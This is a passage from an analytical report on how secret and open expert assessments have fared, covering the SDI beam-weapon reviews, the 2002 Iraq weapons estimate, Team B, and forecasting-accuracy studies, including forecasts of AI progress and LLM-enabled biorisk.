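Besides more power, a beam weapon would need a beam that stayed narrow over thousands of kilometres, held its aim on a moving missile and switched quickly to the next one. Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that, even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to make an informed decision about whether such weapons would work. They did not expect beam weapons to form a substantial part of any missile defence before 2000.

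The group submitted a report it thought was unclassified in September 1986. In December the SDI office told the group that about half of it was classified, according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*. Members went through the report with officials paragraph by paragraph, and often replaced disputed material with their own calculations or references to published work. Lawyers and security officials across the government then read all 800 pages. The group refused to accept the version it received in March 1987 because so much had been cut, and had to negotiate to get some of the material back.

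Some members suspected a political motive. In *Weinberger's office delays SDI report*, an April 1987 newspaper article, anonymous members said that the secretary of defense's office had objected to parts of the report a week after the department's security experts had cleared it. They also said that General James Abrahamson, the head of SDI, had urged its release, although it criticised his programme.

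The society released the report on April 23, 1987. George Pake, who chaired its review committee, wrote that the security review had affected only a tiny fraction of the text, Physics Today reported. The one significant loss was a detailed discussion of some ways to defeat the defences, a subject the Pentagon also later removed from the Office of Technology Assessment's report.

Pake also wrote that the group had seen classified information and therefore knew that no existing secret would overturn its main conclusions. An uncleared group could not have said this, even if it had done the same calculations. Pake's statement was a direct answer to officials who, as Ellsberg described, dismiss outside experts for not having seen the secret reports.

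Publishing the calculations also let opponents challenge them. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote a 70-page critique, and the two sides argued over ten technical points in Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel's *Debate on APS directed energy weapons study*. One was whether a missile could spin to spread a laser's heat over its surface. The Heritage Foundation's *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* quoted Canavan and Lowell Wood as saying that the spin would strain the missile's walls, so designers would have to strengthen them and reduce the payload.

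### The Defense Science Board's advice

The Defense Science Board's SDI panel met three times in February and March 1988. The SDI office briefed the panel, which also talked to the secretary of defense and senior generals. In its nine-page published report, the Defense Science Board (1988) advised the Pentagon to replace the single large first phase with a series of smaller steps, each useful in itself. The first step would be up to 100 ground-based interceptors, which might stop an accidental launch or a small attack. Space-based interceptors would come fifth and beam weapons last.

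The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) described this as advice to cut the initial deployment sharply. So a panel that was close to the Pentagon and relied mostly on officials' briefings told the secretary that the official plan was too ambitious, and meeting in secret does not seem to have discouraged it from saying so.

The Office of Technology Assessment had asked whether the defences would work, while the Defense Science Board panel asked how best to reach a goal that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already set. The panel suggested that a programme with early benefits would win more support, and it wanted the department to put the burden of proof on anyone who said that the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences ruled out a test. Its report would have been little help to a legislator who doubted the goal itself.

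### Which judgments held up

The United States had no beam weapons defending it from missiles in 2000. In 2010 an aircraft with an iodine laser destroyed a test missile while its engines were still burning. The laser's power was in the megawatt range, hundreds of times higher than Bloembergen and colleagues had recorded but hundreds of times lower than they thought a national defence would need. The Pentagon cancelled the project soon afterwards.

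Doubts about the first phase also proved justified. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Strategic Defense System* (1990) that the SDI office could not support the deployment decisions then on its schedule. The SDI office estimated that the first phase would cost between $69.6 billion and $87 billion, and it would not have tested the whole system by 1993. The government never deployed the first phase.

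Some of the criticisms were never tested. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the programme lost much of its purpose and money. Nobody built the full system, so nobody found out whether its software would have failed. The Defense Science Board's first step came closest to what the United States eventually built. From 2004 the military installed a few dozen ground-based interceptors to defend against small attacks, but they missed their targets in many tests. The board had been too confident when it wrote in 1988 that such a system was within demonstrated technical capabilities.

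The assessments by Carter, the Office of Technology Assessment and the physicists involved many of the same people, so they were not independent. Robert Clem of Sandia and the physicist Jeremiah Sullivan belonged to both the physicists' study group and the office's 1988 panel. Michael May of Livermore was on that panel and on Pake's review committee, and Carter had thanked both Clem and May for their help. Townes reviewed Carter's paper as well as the physicists' report. Even with open publication, much of the expertise came from a small group of people with clearances, but people outside the group could check the published calculations.

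### Why Congress closed the office

Many critics thought the office was too slow. A full assessment took one to two years, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained in 2001 that reports often arrived after Congress had decided. Supporters replied that the staff also gave briefings, testified and wrote shorter papers while a study was under way. Carter's paper shows the problem with that answer, because it reached Congress quickly but without the board's review.

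The complaints of bias lasted for years. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on SDI "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, replied in 2016 that the staff had seen that the technology would not work as its supporters said, and had reported this. Richard Sclove, another critic of the office, thought it gave the misleading impression that policy analysis could be objective, when researchers have to make value judgments about what to study and how.

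The Congressional Research Service described a more practical complaint, that the office answered mainly to the dozen legislators on its board. Most members of Congress therefore had little personal reason to defend it when others wanted to cut its budget.

The Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995, after Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 and set out to shrink the government. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, praised the office's staff but argued that other agencies and the National Academies, a non-profit scientific body, could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that the General Accounting Office employed auditors, not scientists, and that the Congressional Research Service was already busy with members' requests. The National Academies usually recommend one course of action, while the office had compared several. A proposal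 to move most of the office's staff and about $15 million of its $22 million budget to the Congressional Research Service failed. Congress never repealed the law that created the office.

The missile defence dispute probably made the office some lasting enemies, but it did not clearly cause the closure. The office survived for seven years after its last major SDI report, and the main argument for closing it in 1995 was that it duplicated work done elsewhere. Johns blamed a new kind of legislator who, he said, already knew the answers and did not want facts.

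### The Government Accountability Office

Congress turned to its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004), to fill some of the gap. GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. The National Academies helped it convene 35 outside experts. By 2019 GAO had produced 16 assessments, about as many as the Office of Technology Assessment finished in one year. The Congressional Research Service reported that GAO set up a science and technology team of 49 analysts in 2019 and planned to expand it to 140.

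GAO has an auditor's right to see agency records, employs staff with clearances, and publishes policy options much as the Office of Technology Assessment did. But it has no board of legislators from both parties and chambers to choose the subjects of its assessments and review the results. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive the old office, but the final spending law left the money out.

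GAO has since examined generative AI. Its 2024 and 2025 assessments covered how companies train and test their models, how people might misuse them, and how they affect workers and the environment. In the 2025 assessment, GAO said it was hard to make definitive statements about the risks, partly because private developers did not disclose some key technical information. GAO has a legal right to federal records but no general right to those of private companies.

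## What inquiries found in failed intelligence estimates

The Office of Technology Assessment and GAO published most of their work, so anyone could check it for mistakes. Outsiders can seldom check a National Intelligence Estimate unless it fails so badly that an inquiry opens the files, as happened with the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The fullest accounts are the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). President George W. Bush appointed the commission, and a court ruled that FACA did not apply to it.

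### How agencies write an estimate

A member of Congress, a military commander or an official in the executive branch can ask for an estimate. The National Intelligence Council, a small office serving the head of the intelligence agencies, sets out the questions and puts one of its officers in charge. Specialists from each agency then meet to argue over a draft. They aim to give their collective judgment "without unnecessary hedging or ambiguity". Those who cannot persuade the others may add a written dissent. A panel of outside experts usually reviews the result, and the estimate includes a summary of their views. The heads of the agencies then approve the estimate, typically on the day they receive it.

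In 2002 the director of central intelligence, who also ran the CIA, chaired that last meeting. The other agency heads could dissent but could not outvote the director. The director of national intelligence took over this role in 2005.

Estimates also give confidence levels, which describe how good the evidence and reasoning are. These are separate from probability terms such as "likely", which describe the chance that something is true. An agency can judge an event likely but have low confidence in that judgment if a single new report might change it.

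An intelligence estimate usually takes three to six months to produce, according to the Senate committee. The Iraq estimate took less than three weeks, because senators wanted it before they voted on authorising a war. The officers in charge copied much of the text from earlier papers, held one day-long meeting of analysts and did not consult the outside panel. Government specialists had been disputing a central piece of evidence for well over a year, but the council's vice chairman later said that the panel would have changed nothing, since "there was nobody out there with different views".

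### The premise

The agencies stated in the estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the March 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and appeared to have destroyed its stocks of biological weapons soon after the Gulf War that year.

Analysts had reason to suspect Iraq. In 1991 they discovered that its nuclear programme was far larger than any agency had thought, and Iraq then lied to United Nations inspectors for years. After the inspectors left in 1998, American agencies had no human source in the country reporting on these weapons.

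The agencies treated the resulting lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding things. They expressed high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of the weapons programmes. Officers who gathered intelligence had instructions to find out where the weapons were, not whether they existed. Analysts tended to believe sources who reported weapons and to assume that those who denied them were lying or ignorant.

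Some judgments also depended on a chain of earlier guesses. Analysts took a certain tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. From this they inferred that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons, and from that they inferred that it had restarted production and might have stockpiled 500 tonnes. If, for illustration, each of these three steps had a 70 percent chance of being right given that the previous one was, the whole chain would have a 34 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of being right. The committee found that the agencies had not told their readers how uncertain the earlier steps were.

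### Curveball

The case that Iraq had biological weapons relied mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile factories for biological agents. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) distributed almost 100 reports of what he said. The Germans would not let Americans question him. The presidential commission found that the DIA branch that handled the reports did not try to check his story because it thought that was the analysts' job.

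The only American official who met Curveball before the war was a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA. When they met in May 2000, the specialist noticed that Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. On February 4, 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell spoke at the United Nations, the specialist read a draft of Powell's speech and emailed these concerns to a CIA manager, but the doubts about Curveball never reached Powell.

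Three other sources each provided one report that seemed to support Curveball. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, and the agencies used it in the estimate. Satellite photographs also reassured analysts by showing buildings where Curveball had said they would be, but showed no mobile factories. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that without Curveball, one could honestly say only that Iraq would have a motive to build such factories and was trying to buy suitable parts.

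No agency significantly dissented from the biological section. But since all of them relied on the same man, their agreement was worth little more than one agency's opinion. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgment depended mainly on aluminium tubes. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 of them, made of a strong alloy that it was not allowed to import in that form. The CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate the kind of uranium that bombs need. The gas spins inside a tube called a rotor, and a thick wall makes the rotor heavy and hard to keep stable.

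The CIA published its view on April 10, 2001. The Energy Department, which has the government's leading nuclear specialists, disagreed the next day because the tubes were half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990. Within a month it had found a better explanation for the tubes. Iraq had long used similar ones to make artillery rockets.

The table compares the tubes with these rockets and with three centrifuge designs, including those of the pioneers Jesse Beams and Gernot Zippe.

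| | Length (mm) | Outer diameter (mm) | Wall thickness (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq was trying to buy | 900 | 81 | 3.3 |
| Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | 900 | 81 | 3.3 |
| Iraq's early oil centrifuge | 651 | 96 | 6 |
| Beams centrifuge | about 900 | 76.2 | 3.2 |
| Zippe centrifuge, closest version | 332 | 76.2 | 1 |

The CIA's table, which the agencies printed in the estimate, left out the rocket tubes and gave Zippe's wall thickness as 2.8 millimetres. Energy Department analysts contacted Zippe, who confirmed that the walls were never thicker than 1 millimetre. The Beams design was a closer match, but nobody had made it work for large-scale enrichment, and Iraq had abandoned it.

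The CIA also argued that Iraq was paying too much for the tubes, hiding its purchases and demanding more precision than a rocket needs. But the price was at most $17.50 a tube, less than the $19.27 an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department for a less exacting version. Iraq also used front companies even for goods it could buy legally. The precision was a better reason for suspicion. Rocket engineers at the Defense Department agreed it was excessive, but said that inexperienced designers often ask for more precision than they need.

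The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official experts on conventional weapons, backed the CIA. This made CIA analysts more confident, although the center's rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket and said they had not received the Energy Department's report on it. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency decided it did not need them because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

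### What the reviewers were told

On September 16, 2002, the CIA gave a team of outside contractors reports on the tubes, and the next day they concluded that the tubes suited centrifuges better than rockets. All their material came from the CIA, including the Army centre's mistaken analysis, and they did not speak to the Energy Department or the Army centre for the review. They thought Iraq was testing the tubes at pressures too high for a rocket, but Energy Department analysts said the contractors had never received the data showing that rocket motors reach such pressures.

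In January 2003, CIA analysts consulted the Defense Department's rocket engineers, who told them the tubes were perfectly usable for rockets. One engineer thought the analysts were trying to get him to say the opposite. The CIA's centrifuge analyst said he withheld the tubes' wall thickness because the engineers lacked the clearance to see it, but the engineers remembered receiving it. If the analyst was right, the classification rules kept a basic measurement from the people best able to interpret it.

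Another group of contractors spun the tubes to see whether they could survive in a centrifuge. Explaining why the Energy Department had not taken part, the CIA's analyst said, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." The CIA first reported five tests, including one in which a tube ran at 90,000 revolutions per minute for two hours. After questions from the Energy Department, it corrected this to 31 tests and 65 minutes. A working centrifuge has to run at that speed for years.

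The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote long dissents in the estimate, arguing that the tubes were probably for rockets. But the Energy Department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its moves to keep its nuclear scientists together and reports that it was seeking uranium from Niger. The main evidence for those reports turned out to be forged. Only the State Department's bureau rejected the overall conclusion. The director of central intelligence, George Tenet, said he had not known about the dispute over the tubes until September 2002.

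The public learned even less. The declassified paper the CIA released in October 2002 mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not name their agencies. A private research group, the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), had already made the dispute public. According to ISIS (2003), senior officials at first spoke as if nobody disagreed and, when they had to admit the disagreement, tried to discredit the dissenters' analysis.

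The International Atomic Energy Agency answered most of the question before the war. Its inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, found 13,000 finished rockets and traced records that explained the demand for precision. Iraqi engineers had orders to improve the rocket without redesigning it, so tightening the specifications was one of the few changes they could make. The agency's head reported publicly on March 7, 2003, that the inspectors had found no evidence of any other use. The CIA replied, mostly in papers for senior officials, that Iraq was fooling the inspectors. The inspectors were right because they could visit the factory and question the engineers, access that no American security clearance provided.

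### Was it groupthink?

The Senate committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgments were either overstated or not supported by the underlying intelligence. It blamed groupthink, citing evidence that analysts had considered few alternatives, used information selectively, faced pressure to conform and engaged in collective rationalisation. It also found that nobody had used the standard remedies, such as devil's advocates or "red teams" that argue the opposite case. The presidential commission wrote in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments on Iraq's weapons. It gave more weight to the lack of good sources, technical mistakes, and the agencies' failure to say how much they were assuming.

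Groupthink in Janis's sense requires people to have suppressed doubts, and there is some evidence that they did. The Energy Department's analyst told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme, though the analyst denied any political pressure. Cirincione (2005) pointed to another passage in the commission's report, about two CIA analysts who lost their posts for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. That happened after the invasion, so it cannot explain the estimate, but it may reflect how the agency treated doubters.

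Most of the record fits a different explanation: the analysts shared a premise and a source, and would probably have made the same mistakes if each had worked alone. Two agencies disputed the CIA's view of the tubes in writing, and one of them rejected the main nuclear conclusion. On biological weapons, the analysts seem to have sincerely believed what they wrote. The political scientist Robert Jervis objected in 2006 that Janis had described small groups meeting face to face, whereas hundreds of people in separate agencies had worked on Iraq.

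Both inquiries said they found no evidence that political pressure changed the analysts' judgments. The dates partly support this finding. Estimates of Iraq's biological programme began to rise in 2000, before President Bush took office, and the CIA reached its view of the tubes five months before the attacks of September 11, 2001. But the agencies did not jointly judge that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme until October 2002, when the administration was already arguing for action. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) said the shift in the estimate suggested undue influence but did not prove it.

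The inquiries relied heavily on what analysts said about themselves, and people do not always notice or admit that they are giving superiors what they want. Neither inquiry examined whether officials had described the intelligence honestly to the public, a question the Senate committee took up later. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel* quotes the committee's chairman, Jay Rockefeller, as saying that the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or nonexistent.

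Poor sourcing explains most of the error on biological weapons. Compartmentalization kept anyone from correcting it, because doubts about the sources stayed in cables and emails that most analysts never saw. On the aluminum tubes, the right answer was already in writing, but the CIA, which had the best access to the president, ran the tests, chose the reviewers and wrote the main text. Asking for written dissents was not enough to offset that control. A reader who counted agencies would have sided with the CIA, although the government's centrifuge specialists disagreed with it.

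Publishing the whole estimate might have exposed sources, but publishing only the dimensions of the tubes would have risked much less, since Iraq already knew them. An outside rocket engineer might well have recognised the dimensions.

### Team B

Another possible remedy is to have a second cleared panel challenge the first. The CIA tried this in 1976, after the president's board of outside intelligence advisers complained that estimates of Soviet military power were too optimistic. George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, agreed to let panels of outside experts see the same secret evidence as the government's analysts and write competing assessments. The outsiders became known as Team B. One panel studied Soviet air defences against low-flying aircraft, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and a third, by far the best known, studied Soviet strategic objectives.

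The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the panel on objectives. Its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Paul Wolfowitz, who held that post during the Iraq war. The panel stated openly in its report that the organisers had picked people known for "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies held. The organisers did not set up a panel of people with a less sombre view.

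The panel accused the agencies of counting weapons while ignoring what Soviet leaders wrote about using them, and of assuming that those leaders thought like Americans. These criticisms of method were reasonable, but many of the panel's own judgments were too alarming. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. When it found no sign of a working Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that one might already have been deployed. Analysts made the same mistake about Iraq 26 years later, when they took missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

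Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA, later judged that nearly all of Team B's specific criticisms of the agencies' estimates were wrong. The missile panel had argued that Soviet missiles were more accurate than the agencies thought, but in the 1980s CIA analysts concluded that they had overrated the accuracy of one of the main types.

Accounts of Team B's report appeared in the press within weeks, and opponents of arms control used them as an expert verdict. A defender of the exercise could say that Team B's task was to make the strongest case against the existing view, while the government's analysts made the other one, but that defence would be fair only if readers had treated the report as one side's argument. The government did not declassify the report until 1992, so for about 16 years outsiders could not check the arguments behind the press accounts.

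Team B was inaccurate even though it had access to secret evidence and was independent of the agencies. Its members were chosen for their similar views, so their opinions could only push the estimate in one direction. A competing panel on frontier AI would have the same weakness if an agency chose only people known to think the dangers are exaggerated, or only people known to fear the worst.

### The standards since 2004

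Congress ordered the intelligence agencies to adopt common analytic standards in 2004. The director of national intelligence issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and revised them in 2015. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain why a judgment has changed. The directive also assigns probability ranges to common words for likelihood. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent.

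These rules address several of the faults in the Iraq estimate. An analyst following them would have had to say that the judgment about biological weapons depended largely on a man no American analyst had interviewed. But analysts can report only the doubts they know about, and the directive does not give them access to the compartments that may contain others.

Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues (2019) tested part of the approach by having people grade intelligence reports against the directive's criteria. Individual graders often disagreed, but the average grades of small groups were much more consistent. A team can therefore tell fairly reliably whether a report meets the standards, though this does not show that reports meeting them are more often right.

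The evidence is weaker for analysis of competing hypotheses, one of the best-known techniques that agencies teach. Analysts list several explanations and check every piece of evidence against each of them, looking mainly for evidence that rules an explanation out. Mandeep Dhami and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not on a problem with a known answer. Those who used it did not follow all of its steps. The evidence was mixed on whether the technique reduced the tendency to favour one's first idea, and the technique may have made judgments less consistent.

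### What the agencies have said about AI

In their unclassified annual threat assessment for March 2025, the intelligence agencies treated AI mainly as a matter of rivalry between states. They judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, and that its military probably planned to use language models for deception and fake news. Assessing what China intends to do with AI is the kind of work these agencies exist for, but intercepted messages or satellite photographs are unlikely to show whether a developer can control its own model.

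No National Intelligence Estimate on frontier AI appears to be public, but one may exist, since the government does not always acknowledge its classified estimates. If the government releases the main judgments of such an estimate, the Iraq case suggests that outside experts would also need to see the dissents, which agencies wrote them, and how many independent sources each judgment depends on.

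## How accurate forecasts are with and without classified information

Inquiries usually follow failures, so they give little idea of how often secret assessments are right. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, write that many scholars and officials think critics of US intelligence generalise from a handful of bad cases. Nobody can check this, because the agencies do not systematically score their estimates. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many people in the agencies resisted such scoring. A few researchers have nevertheless scored large sets of forecasts that include successes as well as failures.

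### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose an analyst sees an 80 percent chance that a government will fall this year:

- It falls: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- It survives: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. People get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

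An average Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. They discriminate well if they give clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Someone who says 60 percent before every wet day and 40 percent before every dry one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. The second forecaster is far more useful, because anyone who notices the pattern can tell from the forecast whether it will rain.

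If o is the share of events that happened, then:

average Brier score = o(1 − o) + calibration error − discrimination

The term o(1 − o) is the score of someone who gives every event the probability o.

### Canadian intelligence forecasts

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts made between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in the internal versions of their reports but not in the finished ones. Two experts from outside the unit judged what had happened, and they agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts that both checked.

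The analysts' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074, where 0 is perfect. In 94 percent of cases, the analysts gave more than a 50 percent chance to the outcome that occurred. Their forecasts explained 76 percent of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best political forecasters in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

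The analysts' main fault was caution, especially on hard or important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected for it with a formula that moves each probability p away from 50 percent:

corrected probability = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

When *a* is 2.2, a forecast of 75 percent becomes about 92 percent. This correction cut the typical gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. But Mandel and Barnes chose 2.2 because it suited these forecasts, so the correction might improve new ones less.

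Mandel and Barnes had to leave some forecasts out because about a fifth of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes and 16 percent of all the unconditional forecasts were too vague to have a number. The average score rose to 0.090 when they gave the ambiguous outcomes partial credit and to 0.097 when they instead treated the vague forecasts as 50 percent, but both are still good scores. They later extended the work to 3,622 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* and found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because the topics were easy.

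The study shows that analysts inside a closed system can forecast well, but it does not show that secret information helped them, because no group without security clearances answered the same questions. Tetlock's experts had answered different ones. In Policy Options, Mandel was sceptical of both those who would declare a clear victory for the intelligence agencies and those who would explain the results away.

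### A market on the classified network

In 2010 the US intelligence agencies launched a prediction market on their classified network. Participants used points to trade shares that paid out if an event happened, so a share trading at 60 percent of its payout implied a 60 percent chance of the event. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts before funding ended in 2020.

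Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the market with 41 well-regarded intelligence reports, each written by analysts from several agencies. They took 99 questions from the reports and posted them on the market. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts estimated the probability each report implied. The market's probabilities differed from the actual outcomes by 30 percentage points on average, and the reports' by 42. When readers updated their interpretation for later events, the reports' error fell only to 39 points.

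The weak point is the readers' interpretation. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their estimates of what the same report implied differed by 50 points or more. Readers had also given their own forecasts before opening the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, found that these forecasts correlated at 0.52 with what the readers then thought the reports implied. Mandel also scored every kind of forecast in the study:

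| Source of the probability | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own view after reading the report | 0.150 |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' interpretation of the report, updated for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' interpretation of the report | 0.252 |

Readers working alone did about as well as the market. They did slightly better than it after reading the reports, but that difference could be due to chance. The reports' poor scores may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of turning someone else's prose into a number. Market participants could also choose their questions, while report writers usually could not.

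Everyone in this study had access to classified material, so it cannot show how much that access helped. But if experienced analysts can differ by 50 percentage points over what a report means, a minister has little chance of reading it correctly. That is a good reason for officials to ask any panel, closed or open, for numerical probabilities.

The agencies hardly used the market. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence products had cited it. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why. Sixty percent mentioned bureaucratic politics, such as analysts' lack of professional incentives to use the market, and 56 percent mentioned that analysts and decision makers had little interest in numerical probabilities.

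### The 30 percent claim

The best-known comparison of forecasters with and without secret information involves the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, funded from 2010 to 2015. The project recruited thousands of volunteers, trained many of them and put some into teams. Each year it named the top 2 percent "superforecasters". In the popular account, these amateurs beat professional analysts who had access to classified information by 30 percent. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) still describes the project as more accurate than such analysts.

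The figure first appeared in *More Chatter Than Needed*, a November 2013 column by David Ignatius in The Washington Post. A participant in the project had told Ignatius that its top forecasters did about 30 percent better than the average for analysts "who could read intercepts and other secret data". The column gave no details of the comparison.

People later cited an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA manager in charge of the tournament, and colleagues. It compared the project with the classified prediction market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. This comparison cannot be the whole source of Ignatius's figure because, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out, fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when his column appeared. Both are managers at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project.

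Goldstein and colleagues calculated an error score of 0.23 for the classified market and 0.15 for the project's best method, a difference of 34.7 percent using unrounded scores. They averaged scores over each question's daily forecasts, so their figures are not comparable with the Canadian ones. Arb Research (2022) objected in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* that the market and the project had combined their forecasts in different ways.

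The project's winning method took recent forecasts from a large pool of volunteers, most of whom were not superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and promising psychological test results, then moved the weighted average away from 50 percent, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts. That last step makes sense when people have different evidence, because if many forecasters each have a separate reason to think an event 70 percent likely, their reasons together may justify a higher figure. The classified market's forecast was its price, without any of these adjustments. Goldstein and colleagues also chose the winning method after seeing the results, although several of the project's other methods scored within 2 percent of it.

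A fairer test compares the classified market with a prediction market the project ran for its volunteers. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), written by two members of Arb, reports that the project's market was about 10 percent more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the classified market. Good Judgment confirmed to Arb that the study did not test superforecasters on their own.

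Better aggregation therefore probably explains much of the famous gap. The two groups also differed in other ways. The project paid its volunteers a little, and some analysts may have treated the market as a break from their specialist work. Still, the analysts could read secret reports as well as everything the volunteers could, and they had no measurable lead in a similar market. One of the project's questions was whether Serbia would officially become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011, a topic newspapers covered well. On questions like these, secret information seems to have helped less than many officials would expect.

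Secret information probably matters more when the answer depends on a plan that someone is hiding. According to IFP, US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high". Users of Metaculus, an open forecasting site, did not put it above 50 percent until mid-February 2022. On February 18, six days before the invasion, they put the chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv at only 15 percent. One memorable case cannot show how much secrets help on average, but a panel without clearances could easily make the same mistake about a foreign government's plans for an AI model.

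### Open forecasts about AI

Nobody appears to have published scores comparing cleared and uncleared forecasters on AI. Forecasters working from open sources have a poor public record on the speed of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, asked superforecasters and subject experts how well AI systems would do on several tests by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

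| Test | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' score was 0.84. All four results depended on the general pace of AI progress, so the errors were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. JASON had made a similar mistake in 2017. Working in the open did not prevent either group from sharing an error.

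AI researchers' forecasts can also change quickly. In the 2022 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2060, but a year later that date had moved to 2047.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the danger from language models. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

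Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but testing in 2025 indicated that OpenAI's o3 already had. By the experts' own reasoning, the risk was therefore probably closer to their higher estimate than to their estimate for the present. They had been asked about a danger and its causes, but their most important mistake was about what existing models could do.

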